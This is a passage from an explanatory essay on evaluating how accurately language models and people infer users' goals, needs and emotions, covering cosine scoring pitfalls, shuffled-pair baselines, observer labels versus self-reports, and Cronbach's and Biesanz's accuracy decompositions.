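The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the needs, the list was the 13 ratings themselves, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1.

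One user wrote about a portable charger. They liked its long battery life and small size but complained that it lost its charge when not in use. Their do-goals were to charge a phone on the go and to travel with a charger that didn't take up too much space. For motor-goals, they mentioned charging it fully before a trip and keeping a cable with it. Their be-goals were to stay connected and to feel safe in knowing that they could contact someone. The guesses received these cosines:

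| | A designer | GPT-4, asked directly | GPT-4, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-goals | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.673 |
| Motor-goals | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.631 |
| Be-goals | 0.571 | 0.586 | 0.363 |

The designer's be-goals included security, being connected, having an impact, being competent, stimulation and autonomy. When asked directly, GPT-4 guessed that the user wanted to be connected, reachable, organised and efficient. A human judge might well prefer one answer to the other, but the cosines differ by only 0.015, and the study doesn't establish how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

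Some of the larger differences in score may come from wording. For do-goals, both GPT-4 answers were about keeping devices charged while away and saving space in the backpack, yet one scored 0.12 higher. That answer used the phrase "I aim to", as the user and the designer did, while the other was longer and left the phrase out. For be-goals, the user, the designer and GPT-4 when asked directly all wrote "I aspire to", but GPT-4 with voting did not.

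Over all 24 comments, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and the designers with any of the prompts, but with so few comments they could easily have missed a moderate one. GPT-4 beat the designers on some of the goals. GPT-3.5 did well on goals but had trouble with needs, and sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The more elaborate prompts brought no overall improvement.

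The result is now dated, and later studies have used other tasks. Oded and colleagues compared models with people at guessing emotions in personal stories, and ThoughtTrace tested models from 2026 on guessing users' reasons for their messages. Neither used the three levels of goals, so we can't tell from their scores whether models have improved at the designers' task.

Zhu and colleagues hope that models will help designers understand far more users than they could interview. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), which is about inferring young people's mental health from their social media conversations, cautions that predicting what people report does not by itself justify replacing their own accounts. Before asking whether GPT-4's guesses could replace users' reports, we need to know how much of its score came from information about the individual users.

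### A guess that scores well for any user

Zhu and colleagues expected longer comments to be easier to interpret, but found no significant link between a comment's length and how accurately designers or models guessed. They suggest that people and models may have relied on what they already knew, or that even the longest comments contained too little extra information. Either way, much of the score may not depend on what the user wrote.

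The needs ratings show how this can happen. Suppose a user's ratings of the 13 needs, after rescaling, are

(1, .25, 1, .5, .75, .25, .5, 0, .5, .25, .75, 1, .5)

Of the needs that Zhu and colleagues list, this user cares most about autonomy, comfort and security and not at all about morality. A perceiver who hasn't read the comment guesses 0.5 for every need. Multiplying the user's rating for each need by the guess and adding the products gives 3.625. The square root of the sum of squares is about 2.305 for the user's ratings and 1.803 for the guesses. The cosine is therefore 3.625 / (2.305 × 1.803), or about 0.87.

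That score looks excellent even though the guess contains no information about the user. A guess of .25 for every need, or 1 for every need, would also score 0.87, because the cosine ignores the overall size of the numbers. Another perceiver who correctly picks out autonomy, comfort and security as the user's top needs, rates them 1 and rates everything else 0 would score only 0.75.

The problem arises because none of the ratings can be negative. Two lists of positive numbers always point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine is well above zero. The problem would have been worse on the original scale from 1 to 5, where the uniform guess would have scored 0.93.

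One remedy is to subtract each list's average before calculating the cosine, which turns it into a correlation. The perceiver who picked out the top three needs then scores 0.78, and the uniform guess gets no score because its ratings don't vary. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that morality played no explicit part in any of their three product categories. A perceiver could therefore rate morality low for everyone and usually be right, and a correlation would still reward this.

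Text embeddings have a similar problem, though the numbers in them can be negative. Different users' goal statements may have a fairly high cosine because they are all short first-person sentences about using a product. A cosine of 0.586 for be-goals might be impressive if unrelated answers typically score 0.2, but uninformative if they typically score 0.55. The paper does not report scores for unrelated answers.

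### The shuffled-pair baseline

Researchers can find out by matching guesses with the reports of the wrong users. The resulting score is the shuffled-pair baseline. If s(gᵢ, rⱼ) is the score of the guess about user i against the report of user j, then

baseline = average of s(gᵢ, rⱼ) over all pairs where i and j are different users

gain = average of s(gᵢ, rᵢ) − baseline

For Zhu and colleagues' study, one would calculate the cosine between GPT-4's guess about the charger's owner and the do-goals of each of the other 23 users. Repeating this for all 24 guesses gives 552 mismatched pairs, whose average cosine is the baseline. To check whether the gain over this baseline could be due to luck, one would randomly reassign the reports to users several thousand times and count how often the resulting average is at least as high as the average for the correct pairs. Zhu and colleagues published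 their data and code, so none of this would require new participants.

The choice of wrong users also matters. A guess about a phone charger will fit a report about a vacuum cleaner badly, so a model could beat the baseline just by identifying which product the comment was about. Shuffling only within each category of eight comments would be a harder test, with 168 mismatched pairs. The best test would have many people comment on the same charger, because a model could then beat the baseline only by picking up differences between the people.

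Subtracting the baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model's guesses average 0.59 against the right users' reports and 0.52 against the wrong users' reports, while a designer's guesses average 0.57 and 0.40. The model has the higher raw score, but its gain over the baseline is only 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the designer, because its guesses fit the wrong users' reports almost as well as the right ones.

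To calculate such a baseline, Lewis took three of each perceiver's guesses about each partner, paired them at random with thoughts reported by students in other groups, and had human judges rate the pairs on the usual scale. The baseline was 3.97 out of 100. Perceivers scored 17.96 points higher when their guesses were compared with the partner's actual thoughts, so most of the credit in these conversations depended on what that particular person had been thinking.

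Baselines can be higher. Lewis contrasts the result with an earlier study in which all the targets were new mothers talking about becoming parents. Guesses based on general knowledge accounted for much more of the score in that study, probably because new mothers have many thoughts in common, while the students' conversations could be about anything. Comments about products are more like the new mothers' interviews, since anyone who writes about a portable charger probably wants to charge something.

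A guess can be right and still have a low gain. If most charger owners want to stay connected, a model that guesses this about an owner will usually be right. The baseline only separates this knowledge of owners in general from knowledge of the individual.

### Automatic scoring

Researchers have been testing whether programs can replace human judges by comparing how both score the same guesses. An early study, *Predicting Empathic Accuracy from User-Designer Interviews* (Nguyen, Beck and Holtta-Otto, 2023), found that embedding similarity was a surprisingly promising guide to designers' accuracy, and that training on human ratings did not necessarily improve it. In *Large Language Models for Predicting Empathic Accuracy*, Fabunmi, Halgamuge and colleagues tested six embedding models on more than 400 guesses by designers and found that training did improve the results. They warn that choosing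 a model for its results on general language tasks can lead to errors in judging a designer.

A much larger comparison, *Computational Modeling of Thought-Feeling Accuracy Using Sentence Embeddings*, covers more than 29,000 pairs of thoughts and guesses from ten earlier studies. It tests 14 ready-made models and two trained for the task. The preliminary results show strong associations with human ratings, but more disagreement where accuracy is low. This is a problem because low accuracy is normal. In the couples study, the average score was about 20 percent.

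One possible reason for the disagreement is that embeddings depend strongly on subject matter. Suppose a woman reports thinking "I'm glad we're finally talking about money", and her partner guesses "She hates talking about money". A human judge would probably give the guess no points, but an embedding model could easily give it a fairly high cosine similarity, because both sentences are about feelings towards the same conversation.

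A language model can instead read both texts and apply written instructions much as a human judge would. ThoughtTrace used this method, with scores from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100 converts the models' average of 2.93 for guessing reasons to 48 percent. This figure cannot meaningfully be compared with the couples' score, which was less than half as high, because ThoughtTrace used a different scale and different judges. Its models also guessed the reasons for written messages, whereas the couples guessed passing thoughts in an argument.

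There is some evidence that model judges can agree well with people. *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading* had language models mark written answers to a mind-reading test taken by people aged 13 to 30. Compared with trained human coders, the models were more than 90 percent accurate on average. (As with any percentage of matches, this is less impressive if most answers deserve the same mark.)

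In *When large language models are reliable for judging empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues compared models with experts and with paid non-experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The models judged almost as well as the experts and much better than the non-experts, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026). But the models were judging how empathic the conversation was, which anyone can assess from the text. Their success at this does not guarantee that they can judge whether a guess matches a private note.

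A model judge might also favour guesses worded the way it would word them. Users' notes are often short and clumsy, while models tend to write complete, polished sentences, so a judge that scored polished wording higher would favour model guesses over human ones. In ThoughtTrace, no model graded its own guesses, which reduces the risk. Zhu and colleagues' scoring could have a related problem, because OpenAI made their embedding model and both of the models they tested. They did not check whether another company's embedding model would give the same result.

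Researchers can test fairly easily whether a model judge prefers a particular writing style. They can have every guess reworded in the same plain style and scored again by the same judges, ideally models from several developers. If one model's lead shrinks, part of it came from style. Researchers can also have people rate a sample of the guesses without knowing who wrote them. Including some guesses paired with the wrong reports shows whether the model judge gives credit where the human judges give none.

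## Labels from outside observers in place of the user's report

All the scores described so far need a report from the user, and most chat logs don't contain one. Researchers who study logs therefore usually have someone else judge what each user wanted. This observer may be a student, a paid worker or, increasingly, a language model. We call these judgements observer labels.

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do with M365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace chatbot. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026 into categories such as looking up information and refining text. They did not ask the users what they had wanted, and Microsoft did not let anyone read the prompts, to protect privacy.

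Researchers often check such labels by having several observers label the same items and measuring how well they agree. High agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the observers are right about the user.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement among observers is a form of reliability, which is how consistently a measurement repeats. It doesn't guarantee validity, which is how well the measurement captures what it is meant to. In a study described below, someone typed "photosynthesis" into Google because they wanted a picture. Two observers who saw only that word would probably agree, wrongly, that the person wanted text.

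Adding observers would not solve this problem. A majority vote can correct one observer's mistake, but not a mistake they all make because they lack the same information.

Agreement does set an upper limit on accuracy. When two observers choose different labels for the same case, at most one of them can match the user's own label. If they agree on a share a of the cases, then

average accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

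Two observers who agree on 66 percent of cases can therefore match the users' reports on at most 83 percent, averaged across the two observers. Their agreement sets no lower limit, because even observers who always agree could be wrong every time.

The figure of 66 percent comes from *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For* (2022), in which two annotators sorted search missions (series of searches with one purpose) into three types of intent. To keep a "high quality ground truth", the researchers removed the third of the missions on which the annotators had not settled on the same type. The remaining missions are the ones whose purpose looked obvious, so a program will probably score better on them than on searches in general. They also include any cases like "photosynthesis", where both annotators agreed because they made the same mistake.

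### Searchers and assessors label the same queries

Measuring validity also requires labels from the users. In *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013) collected labels for web searches from both users and outside assessors. The users were eleven of the researchers' colleagues, all scientists or PhD students, who installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Google queries. They occasionally filled in a form about their queries from the previous 48 hours, leaving out any they wanted to keep private, and labelled 605 queries in total. Four of the researchers then filled in the same form as outside assessors, with at least two judging each query.

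The form covered seven aspects of what the searcher wanted. The topic was chosen from 17 subjects. The action type was finding information, doing something such as booking a ticket, or reaching a particular website. The form of result was text, image, video, map or other. The other four aspects were rated on four-point scales: how much the source's trustworthiness mattered, how much the search depended on a time, how much it depended on a place, and how specific a result the searcher wanted.

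The table gives the average kappa between pairs of assessors, which measures reliability, and between assessors and searchers, which measures validity.

| | Between assessors | Assessors and searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Action type | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Form of result | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Trustworthy source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | 0.26 | 0.05 |

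Time shows the problem most clearly. With a kappa of 0.48 between assessors, a researcher who had never asked the searchers might have considered the labels good enough to use. Against the searchers' own labels, kappa was only 0.14. Time was also more reliable than form of result, but less valid, so reliability doesn't even show which labels to trust most. (Source trustworthiness is the one aspect on which assessors agreed better with searchers than with each other, but both figures are close to chance.)

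The wording of the queries helps explain the result. Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues (2012), in *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent*, describe the same 605 queries and report that searchers marked 90 of them as highly dependent on time. Only two of the 90 contained a word related to time. None of the 33 queries for which searchers wanted an image contained a word like "image" or "picture". Someone who types the name of a restaurant may want to know whether it is open tonight or who used to own it, and the query is the same either way. The assessors probably agreed with one another about time because they made similar assumptions about what such queries usually mean. Topic is easier to judge because a query's words normally show what it is about.

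Part of the gap may have other causes. The assessors belonged to the team that designed the form, so they may have shared an understanding of its categories that the searchers lacked. On the four-point scales, a searcher who habitually chose 4 where the assessors chose 3 would lower agreement even if everyone understood the query the same way. Searchers may also have forgotten what they wanted or filled in the form carelessly. But carelessness should have affected every aspect, and the same searchers agreed moderately well with the assessors on topic and place.

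The sample was also small and unusual. Some of the 11 searchers contributed far more queries than others, and together they marked 546 of the 605 queries as searches for information. A high kappa is hard to reach when one category is this common, as in the earlier kappa example, and this could partly explain the low figures for action type.

Verberne and colleagues advise researchers to use searchers' own labels as test data where possible. A year earlier, Lewandowski and colleagues had instead recommended expert judges with clear instructions, after finding many implausible answers in their survey. But Verberne's assessors were experts who had designed the form themselves, and their agreement with searchers on action type, which was also the basis of Lewandowski's categories, was barely above chance. Experts may apply categories more carefully than people answering a pop-up survey, but they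 can't see information that isn't in the query.

More information can help observers agree on labels. In *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017), three graduate students sorted image searches into three types of intent. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.673 when they used scenarios collected in a survey and 0.375 when they used search logs. A chat usually contains more text than a search query, so observers may do better with chats than Verberne's assessors did with searches.

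### Authors and readers of social media posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with longer texts and included language models among the observers. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload screenshots of their own posts from the past year. For each post, the users selected every emotion they thought it expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral" if there was none. This produced 729 posts labeled by the people who wrote them.

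Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, all now old, did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers combined the labels within each group by majority vote and compared the result with the author's labels. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Anger, love and sadness were among the easier emotions, and relief was among the hardest.

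They also calculated F1, a common score for tasks with several correct answers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of the observers' labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the observers also chose. An observer who ticks every emotion has perfect recall but poor precision. The scores below are averages over all the emotions, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall columns.

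| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models' lead comes entirely from recall. They tended to choose more emotions per post than people did, and almost never chose "neutral". The voting may also have put people at a disadvantage, because if three people each see a different emotion in a post, none of those emotions gets a majority. The models lost fewer labels this way because they generally agreed with one another more than people did. In 84 percent of posts on average, all five models agreed on whether a given emotion was present. The human annotators were unanimous in 70 percent, though unanimity is harder to reach with six people than with five models.

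The models often agreed with one another, but their labels were still far from the authors' own. Models learn from similar text, so they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (2026) reports that five models judging chatbot replies also agreed highly with one another but poorly with users.

When Li and colleagues scored each human annotator separately, those similar to the author did only slightly better than the others, with an average F1 of 0.30 compared with 0.28. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race improved their scores by a statistically significant amount, but the median F1 stayed at 0.4.

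Some of the errors came from observers confusing similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. Merging the 28 options into seven broad groups raised F1 to 0.54 for the models, 0.47 for similar people and 0.45 for the others. Even with the broad groups, then, observers still missed many emotions or saw ones the author hadn't chosen. One author introduced a pet with a smiley and the words "He's a ringneck dove", and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A reader could guess love, but optimism is hard to infer from the sentence.

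Li and colleagues asked writers which emotions their posts expressed, not which ones they had felt, but treat the answers as reports of private states. Someone who posted a cheerful holiday photo during a miserable week could honestly have ticked "joy". The scores therefore measure how well observers recognise the emotions writers think they expressed. Feelings that writers kept out of their posts would presumably be harder to guess, as suggested by observers' poor agreement with some of the speakers in El-Tawil and colleagues' study.

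The post authors' own labels were not perfect either. Two researchers flagged 9.2 percent of them as labels that the post could not reasonably justify. They kept these in the analysis because a label that looks wrong to an outsider may still be right about the author.

The study also casts doubt on using human labels to test models. The models' labels matched the authors' own better than the human labels did. If the human labels had been the answer key, a model would have lost points whenever it recognised an emotion that the people had missed.

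### How researchers label chat logs now

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used observer labels to study whether people change how they use chatbots over time. They had GPT-4o-mini label each conversation with one of nine intents, such as summarising, looking up a fact or generating text. The conversations came from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models.

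The evidence cited for the quality of the intent labels is a kappa of 0.57 between a model and the consensus of human annotators. This figure comes from a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues, which used GPT-4 and a closely related prompt, so it may not apply exactly to GPT-4o-mini. It also measures agreement with other observers, who had not asked the users what they wanted.

Hicke and Tomlinson did check a different label, whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, by each labelling a sample of 300 WildChat conversations without seeing the model's labels. Their kappa with each other was only 0.25, and their kappas with the model were 0.29 and 0.12. Many of the disagreements were about conversations with no real task, as when a user writes "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help. One of them tended to label these completed, and the other did not. The model often labelled them incomplete,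 so its label partly measured whether the user had a concrete task, and Hicke and Tomlinson now interpret it that way. If both of them had also tended to label these conversations incomplete, agreement would have been higher and they might not have noticed the problem.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a model to label signs of users' psychological states, including suicidal and violent thoughts. On a sample of 560 messages, kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. The small difference suggests that the model can nearly replace human raters. But the raters saw only the target message and the three before it, so they could all have misunderstood the same user.

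For the two most sensitive labels, the researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts. So even when the overall kappa is moderate, more than a third of the messages flagged for one label can be wrongly flagged. By reading only flagged messages, the researchers could not find messages the model had missed, or users who had such thoughts but didn't write about them.

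Models can also do the checking. *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures that are easy to overlook, including polished answers that miss the user's goal entirely. The researchers used both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to develop and validate the labelling instructions. Given Li and colleagues' results, agreement between two models that an answer missed the user's goal is weak evidence about what the user wanted.

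### What observer labels are good for

The main advantage of observer labels is scale. A company can't interrupt 175,274 people at work to ask why they typed something, and those who agreed to answer might not be typical. Observers can also label old logs whose users can't be reached.

But scale doesn't make the labels more accurate. Counts and colleagues refined their instructions for the model on examples from WildChat because nobody could read the Copilot prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users differ markedly from Bing Copilot users, and warn against treating WildChat users as typical. If workplace users phrase their requests differently from both groups, the model may make mistakes that never showed up in the WildChat examples.

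Imperfect labels can still be useful for comparisons. Hicke and Tomlinson report that the share of Bing Copilot conversations in which users looked up facts fell from 62 to 49 percent between April and September 2024. Both percentages may be somewhat wrong, but if the model made the same kinds of mistakes throughout, the fall is probably real.

Comparisons between groups are less reliable if labelling mistakes could differ between them. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm or a neutral version of a chatbot. They classified users' messages as carrying out a task, socialising or exploring knowledge, and found a more varied mix of intents with the warm version. Users of that version may have wanted more varied things, but a warm chatbot may also draw friendlier messages from someone who only wants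 a set of slides, and those messages could be misclassified as socialising. Users of the warm version also created 12.3 percent more files, a result that doesn't depend on interpreting their intent.

Observer labels are also the better choice when the question is about the text itself. Readers are the right people to ask whether a message would strike readers as threatening, because the sender may have meant it as a joke. Kumar and colleagues found that experts on supportive communication agreed well about features they could point to in a conversation. The experts' median kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings. Kumar and colleagues think agreement was lower on questions like the second because answering them requires guessing what people intended or felt.

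Observer labels also don't depend on how well users understand themselves or the question. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise more. Some participants rated the version designed to lack empathy as the most empathetic, though the researchers thought it was obviously the least. The researchers are probably right about how much empathy the chatbot's words express, but the participants' own ratings are better evidence of whether they felt that the chatbot cared.

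Empathy researchers still disagree about which kind of label to use. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023) counts 30 datasets labeled by outsiders and 13 labeled by the participants themselves. It also cites work suggesting that outsiders' labels may be more robust. That is a good reason to use outsiders' labels to judge what a text conveys, but consistent labels can still be wrong about what its author wanted.

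Researchers could ask a small share of users about their goals and have a model label everything. *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents* (Ma, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that asks users for labels inside a commercial chatbot with more than 20,000 users. It picks out relevant messages, writes a question about each one on the spot and records the user's answer. Comparing such answers with a model's labels for the same messages would directly measure the validity of the model's labels. Researchers should compare each kind of label separately, since Verberne's assessors did far better on topic than on action type. They would also need to check whether the users who answer resemble those who ignore the question.

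## Accuracy that comes from knowing people in general

A model can match a user's own report without learning anything about that user, even though the report is better evidence of what they want than an outsider's label. Suppose people who ask a chatbot for a dinner recipe rate how much they care about taste, speed and novelty from 0 to 5, and the average ratings are 5, 3 and 1. A model that guesses (5, 3, 1) for everyone will be close to most people's reports, even if it doesn't use their messages.

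One user is in less of a hurry than most and a little more adventurous, and reports (5, 2, 2). The guess has a high correlation with this report, 0.87, even though it captures nothing about how this user differs from other people. If a researcher subtracts the average ratings from both, the report becomes (0, −1, 1), which is this user's difference from the average, and the guess becomes (0, 0, 0).

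### Cronbach's four components

Cronbach's point in 1955 was that a single accuracy score mixes several kinds of knowledge. His analysis applies when a perceiver guesses several people's ratings on several items. Let dᵢⱼ be the error of one guess, meaning the guessed rating of goal j for user i minus the user's own rating. The average squared error then splits exactly into four parts:

average of dᵢⱼ² = d̄² + average of (d̄ᵢ − d̄)² + average of (d̄ⱼ − d̄)² + average of (dᵢⱼ − d̄ᵢ − d̄ⱼ + d̄)²

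Here d̄ is the average error over all guesses, d̄ᵢ is the average error for user i, and d̄ⱼ is the average error for goal j. The table lists the parts in the same order, under Cronbach's names. A smaller error means greater accuracy. The last column uses an example with two users, who report (5, 2, 2) and (5, 4, 0), and a model that guesses (5, 3, 1) for both.

| Component | What the perceiver has to know | Error in the example |
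|---|---|---|
| Elevation | How high people's ratings are overall | 0 |
| Differential elevation | Which users give higher ratings than others across all goals | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which goals people rate highest on average | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | Which users care unusually much or little about a particular goal | 0.67 |

The model is perfect on the first three components, and all of its error is in the fourth. ("Stereotype" here means the average profile of ratings, which need not involve any prejudice about a social group.)

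A correlation across one user's goals ignores elevation and differential elevation, but it still combines stereotype accuracy with differential accuracy. That is why a guess that was the same for everyone could reach 0.87.

### Biesanz's model

In 2010 the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz published the social accuracy model, which uses regression to estimate the two remaining kinds of knowledge separately. If gₚᵢⱼ is perceiver p's guess of how user i rated goal j, then

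gₚᵢⱼ = b₀ₚᵢ + b₁ₚᵢ(rᵢⱼ − mⱼ) + b₂ₚᵢmⱼ + eₚᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the user's own rating of a goal and mⱼ is the average user's rating of the same goal, so rᵢⱼ − mⱼ is how this user differs from the average. The coefficient b₁ measures distinctive accuracy, the part of a score that comes from knowing this difference. The coefficient b₂ measures typical-user accuracy (Biesanz's "normative accuracy"), the part that comes from knowing what people in general would report. The other two terms are the general level of the guesses and the leftover error.

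Each pair of perceiver and user has its own coefficients, so with enough data the model can estimate which perceivers are good at noticing differences between users and which users are easy to judge accurately.

The table applies the equation to three guesses about the user who reported (5, 2, 2).

| Guess | Distinctive accuracy (b₁) | Typical-user accuracy (b₂) | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
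| (5, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| (5, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (3, 2, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The third perceiver knows exactly how this user differs from the average but doesn't know that nearly everyone cares about taste. Its raw correlation is zero, far below that of the model that knows nothing about the user. (With only three goals, the equation always fits perfectly, so a real study needs many more ratings.)

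The result also depends on which group's average the researcher subtracts. Suppose a model guesses that a new father wants a meal he can cook with one hand. This is distinctive knowledge compared with the average of all users, but typical compared with the average of new parents.

Researchers can't subtract an average from free text in this way, but the shuffled-pair baseline serves a similar purpose, because a model that makes the same guess about everyone scores no higher than this baseline.

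### Stereotypes and words in human guesses

People also rely on general knowledge when they guess what others are thinking. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues (2012) showed 161 students interviews with women who had recently had their first child. (This is the study that Lewis later contrasted with conversations between students.) The average student had time for 12 of the 14 interviews. For each one, students guessed the first four thoughts the woman had reported. The guesses earned an average of 24.2 out of 100 points.

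The researchers then paired some of the guesses with the wrong thoughts. Guesses still earned 20.3 points when judges compared them with a different thought by the same woman, and 16.5 points when the thought was another woman's. So about two thirds of the score came from guesses that would have fitted another new mother just as well. Only about 4 points depended on knowing what a woman was thinking at that moment.

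Other judges rated from 1 to 4 how typical each thought and each guess was of a new mother. They gave 3.71 to a thought about how exhausting a newborn is, and 1.71 to a woman's sadness at having lost the person she was before the baby. When a thought was of average typicality, a guess rated one point more typical scored about 7 points higher for accuracy. When the thought was one point less typical than average, more typical guesses scored no higher.

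The study also found that 19 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between thoughts, and only 7 percent from differences between students. Differences between the women contributed almost nothing. The choice of thoughts can therefore affect a score more than the choice of perceiver, which is a reason to give models and people the same items.

Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, expected negative stereotypes to mislead perceivers. They asked 326 White American students to guess the thoughts of nine men from the Middle East studying in the United States. The guesses averaged only 0.09 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, but the more stereotypical ones were again more accurate.

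Hodges and Kezer's best explanation is that the stereotypes were milder than they had expected. Many also had little to do with the Middle East. The 61 themes they had collected from other students included fond childhood memories of playing with friends, and eight research assistants considered only nine of the themes distinctive of Middle Eastern men. Some of what the study counted as stereotyping was probably just knowledge of people in general.

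Neither study shows that people would guess better if they stereotyped on purpose. Hodges and Kezer describe an unpublished experiment, again with new mothers, in which telling perceivers to use stereotypes did not improve their accuracy. They suggest that a stereotypical guess may only reflect some knowledge of the target or the situation.

Guesses that stayed close to what a man said aloud were also more accurate, especially when he was saying roughly what he thought. They were still somewhat more accurate when he wasn't.

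Other experiments support Hall and Schmid Mast's finding that words matter more than visual cues. In one that Hodges and Kezer describe, people who only heard the targets did about as well as people who also saw them. Both groups did better than people who saw the targets but couldn't make out the words. The Perry Lab, the group behind Oded and colleagues' study, reports that seeing the other person did not significantly improve people's judgements of emotion in three studies of Zoom conversations with 710 participants in total.

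People can guess what someone is thinking by combining that person's words, from which they learn what happened, with general knowledge of how people usually react. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched an interview either in its original order or scrambled. The original order helped them guess the person's thoughts, but only those that fitted the conversation at that point. A language model given a transcript has the same two sources, and the same difficulty when someone is thinking about something other than the conversation.

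### Predictable feelings in emotional stories

In the study by Oded and colleagues, models given only transcripts judged storytellers' emotions at least as well as students did. The more predictable those emotions were from knowledge of people in general, the weaker the evidence that the models can understand individuals.

If a man describes the day his father died, almost anyone would guess that he felt very sad and not at all joyful, and his own ratings would probably agree. He may also have felt relieved, because his father had been in pain for years. If he hints at this in the story, a perceiver who notices the hint has learned something about him in particular. But if most of the score comes from guessing his sadness, a perceiver could miss every such hint and still score well.

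The result held when Oded and colleagues analysed positive and negative emotions separately. This check isn't conclusive, because a model that recognised only that a story was sad could rate all the negative emotions high and all the positive ones low.

Even if researchers subtracted the average storyteller's ratings, a model that guessed the usual reaction to a funeral would still appear to have distinctive accuracy, because that average covers weddings as well as funerals. It would be better to compare each storyteller with people who had been through similar events. Researchers could also give the model only a one-line summary, such as "a man describes his father's death". If guesses from the summary scored nearly as well as guesses from the full transcript, most of the score would reflect knowledge of how people react to bereavement.

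Models have a lot of general knowledge about people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In such tests, the test-taker typically reads about a situation and judges what someone in it would most likely feel or how best to handle it. The models, all now old, averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in the original studies of the tests.

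*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) also reports close agreement between models and people. In Suominen's *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (2026), GPT-4 rated emotional videos and images on 48 scales, and 519 people rated their own feelings about them. Because a video contains no information about who is watching it, any success at predicting viewers' feelings from the video alone must come from what viewers have in common.

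The models in Oded and colleagues' study may have used individual details, but they could have done well without them. A newer model might score higher on the same stories, but that wouldn't show whether it had used those details.

### Why an average beats most individuals

The students presumably also knew that people are sad when their fathers die, so general knowledge alone doesn't explain how a model could beat them. A model may also do better because its guess behaves like the average of many people's guesses.

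Each perceiver makes some errors that others don't share. One student who has just been through a divorce may hear anger in every story about a marriage, while another may misread a joke. When a researcher averages many people's ratings, such errors largely cancel out, and what people agree on remains. If perceivers' guesses are about equally spread out, the correlation between their average guess and the target's report is

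R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

Here n is the number of perceivers, r is a single perceiver's average correlation with the report, and c is the average correlation between two perceivers' guesses. Suppose r and c are both 0.5. The average of ten perceivers' guesses then correlates 0.67 with the report, and the average of a hundred correlates 0.70. A single perceiver would have to be much more accurate than usual to match that, even though no one in the group has special insight.

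Adding more perceivers cannot raise the correlation above r/√c, which is 0.71 in this example, because averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone makes.

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) uses the same idea to explain why people often prefer chatbots' sympathetic replies to humans'. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Thornton compares the models to a crowd that the statistician Francis Galton asked to guess an animal's weight at a livestock fair in 1906. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight. Language models learn from text by a huge number of people, so their replies may likewise lose the oddities of any one writer.

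Some evidence suggests that models' replies are unusually uniform. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compares 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 written by people. A single template matched 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies, and 60 to 83 percent in a further sample. The template is a sequence of moves such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing what the person said.

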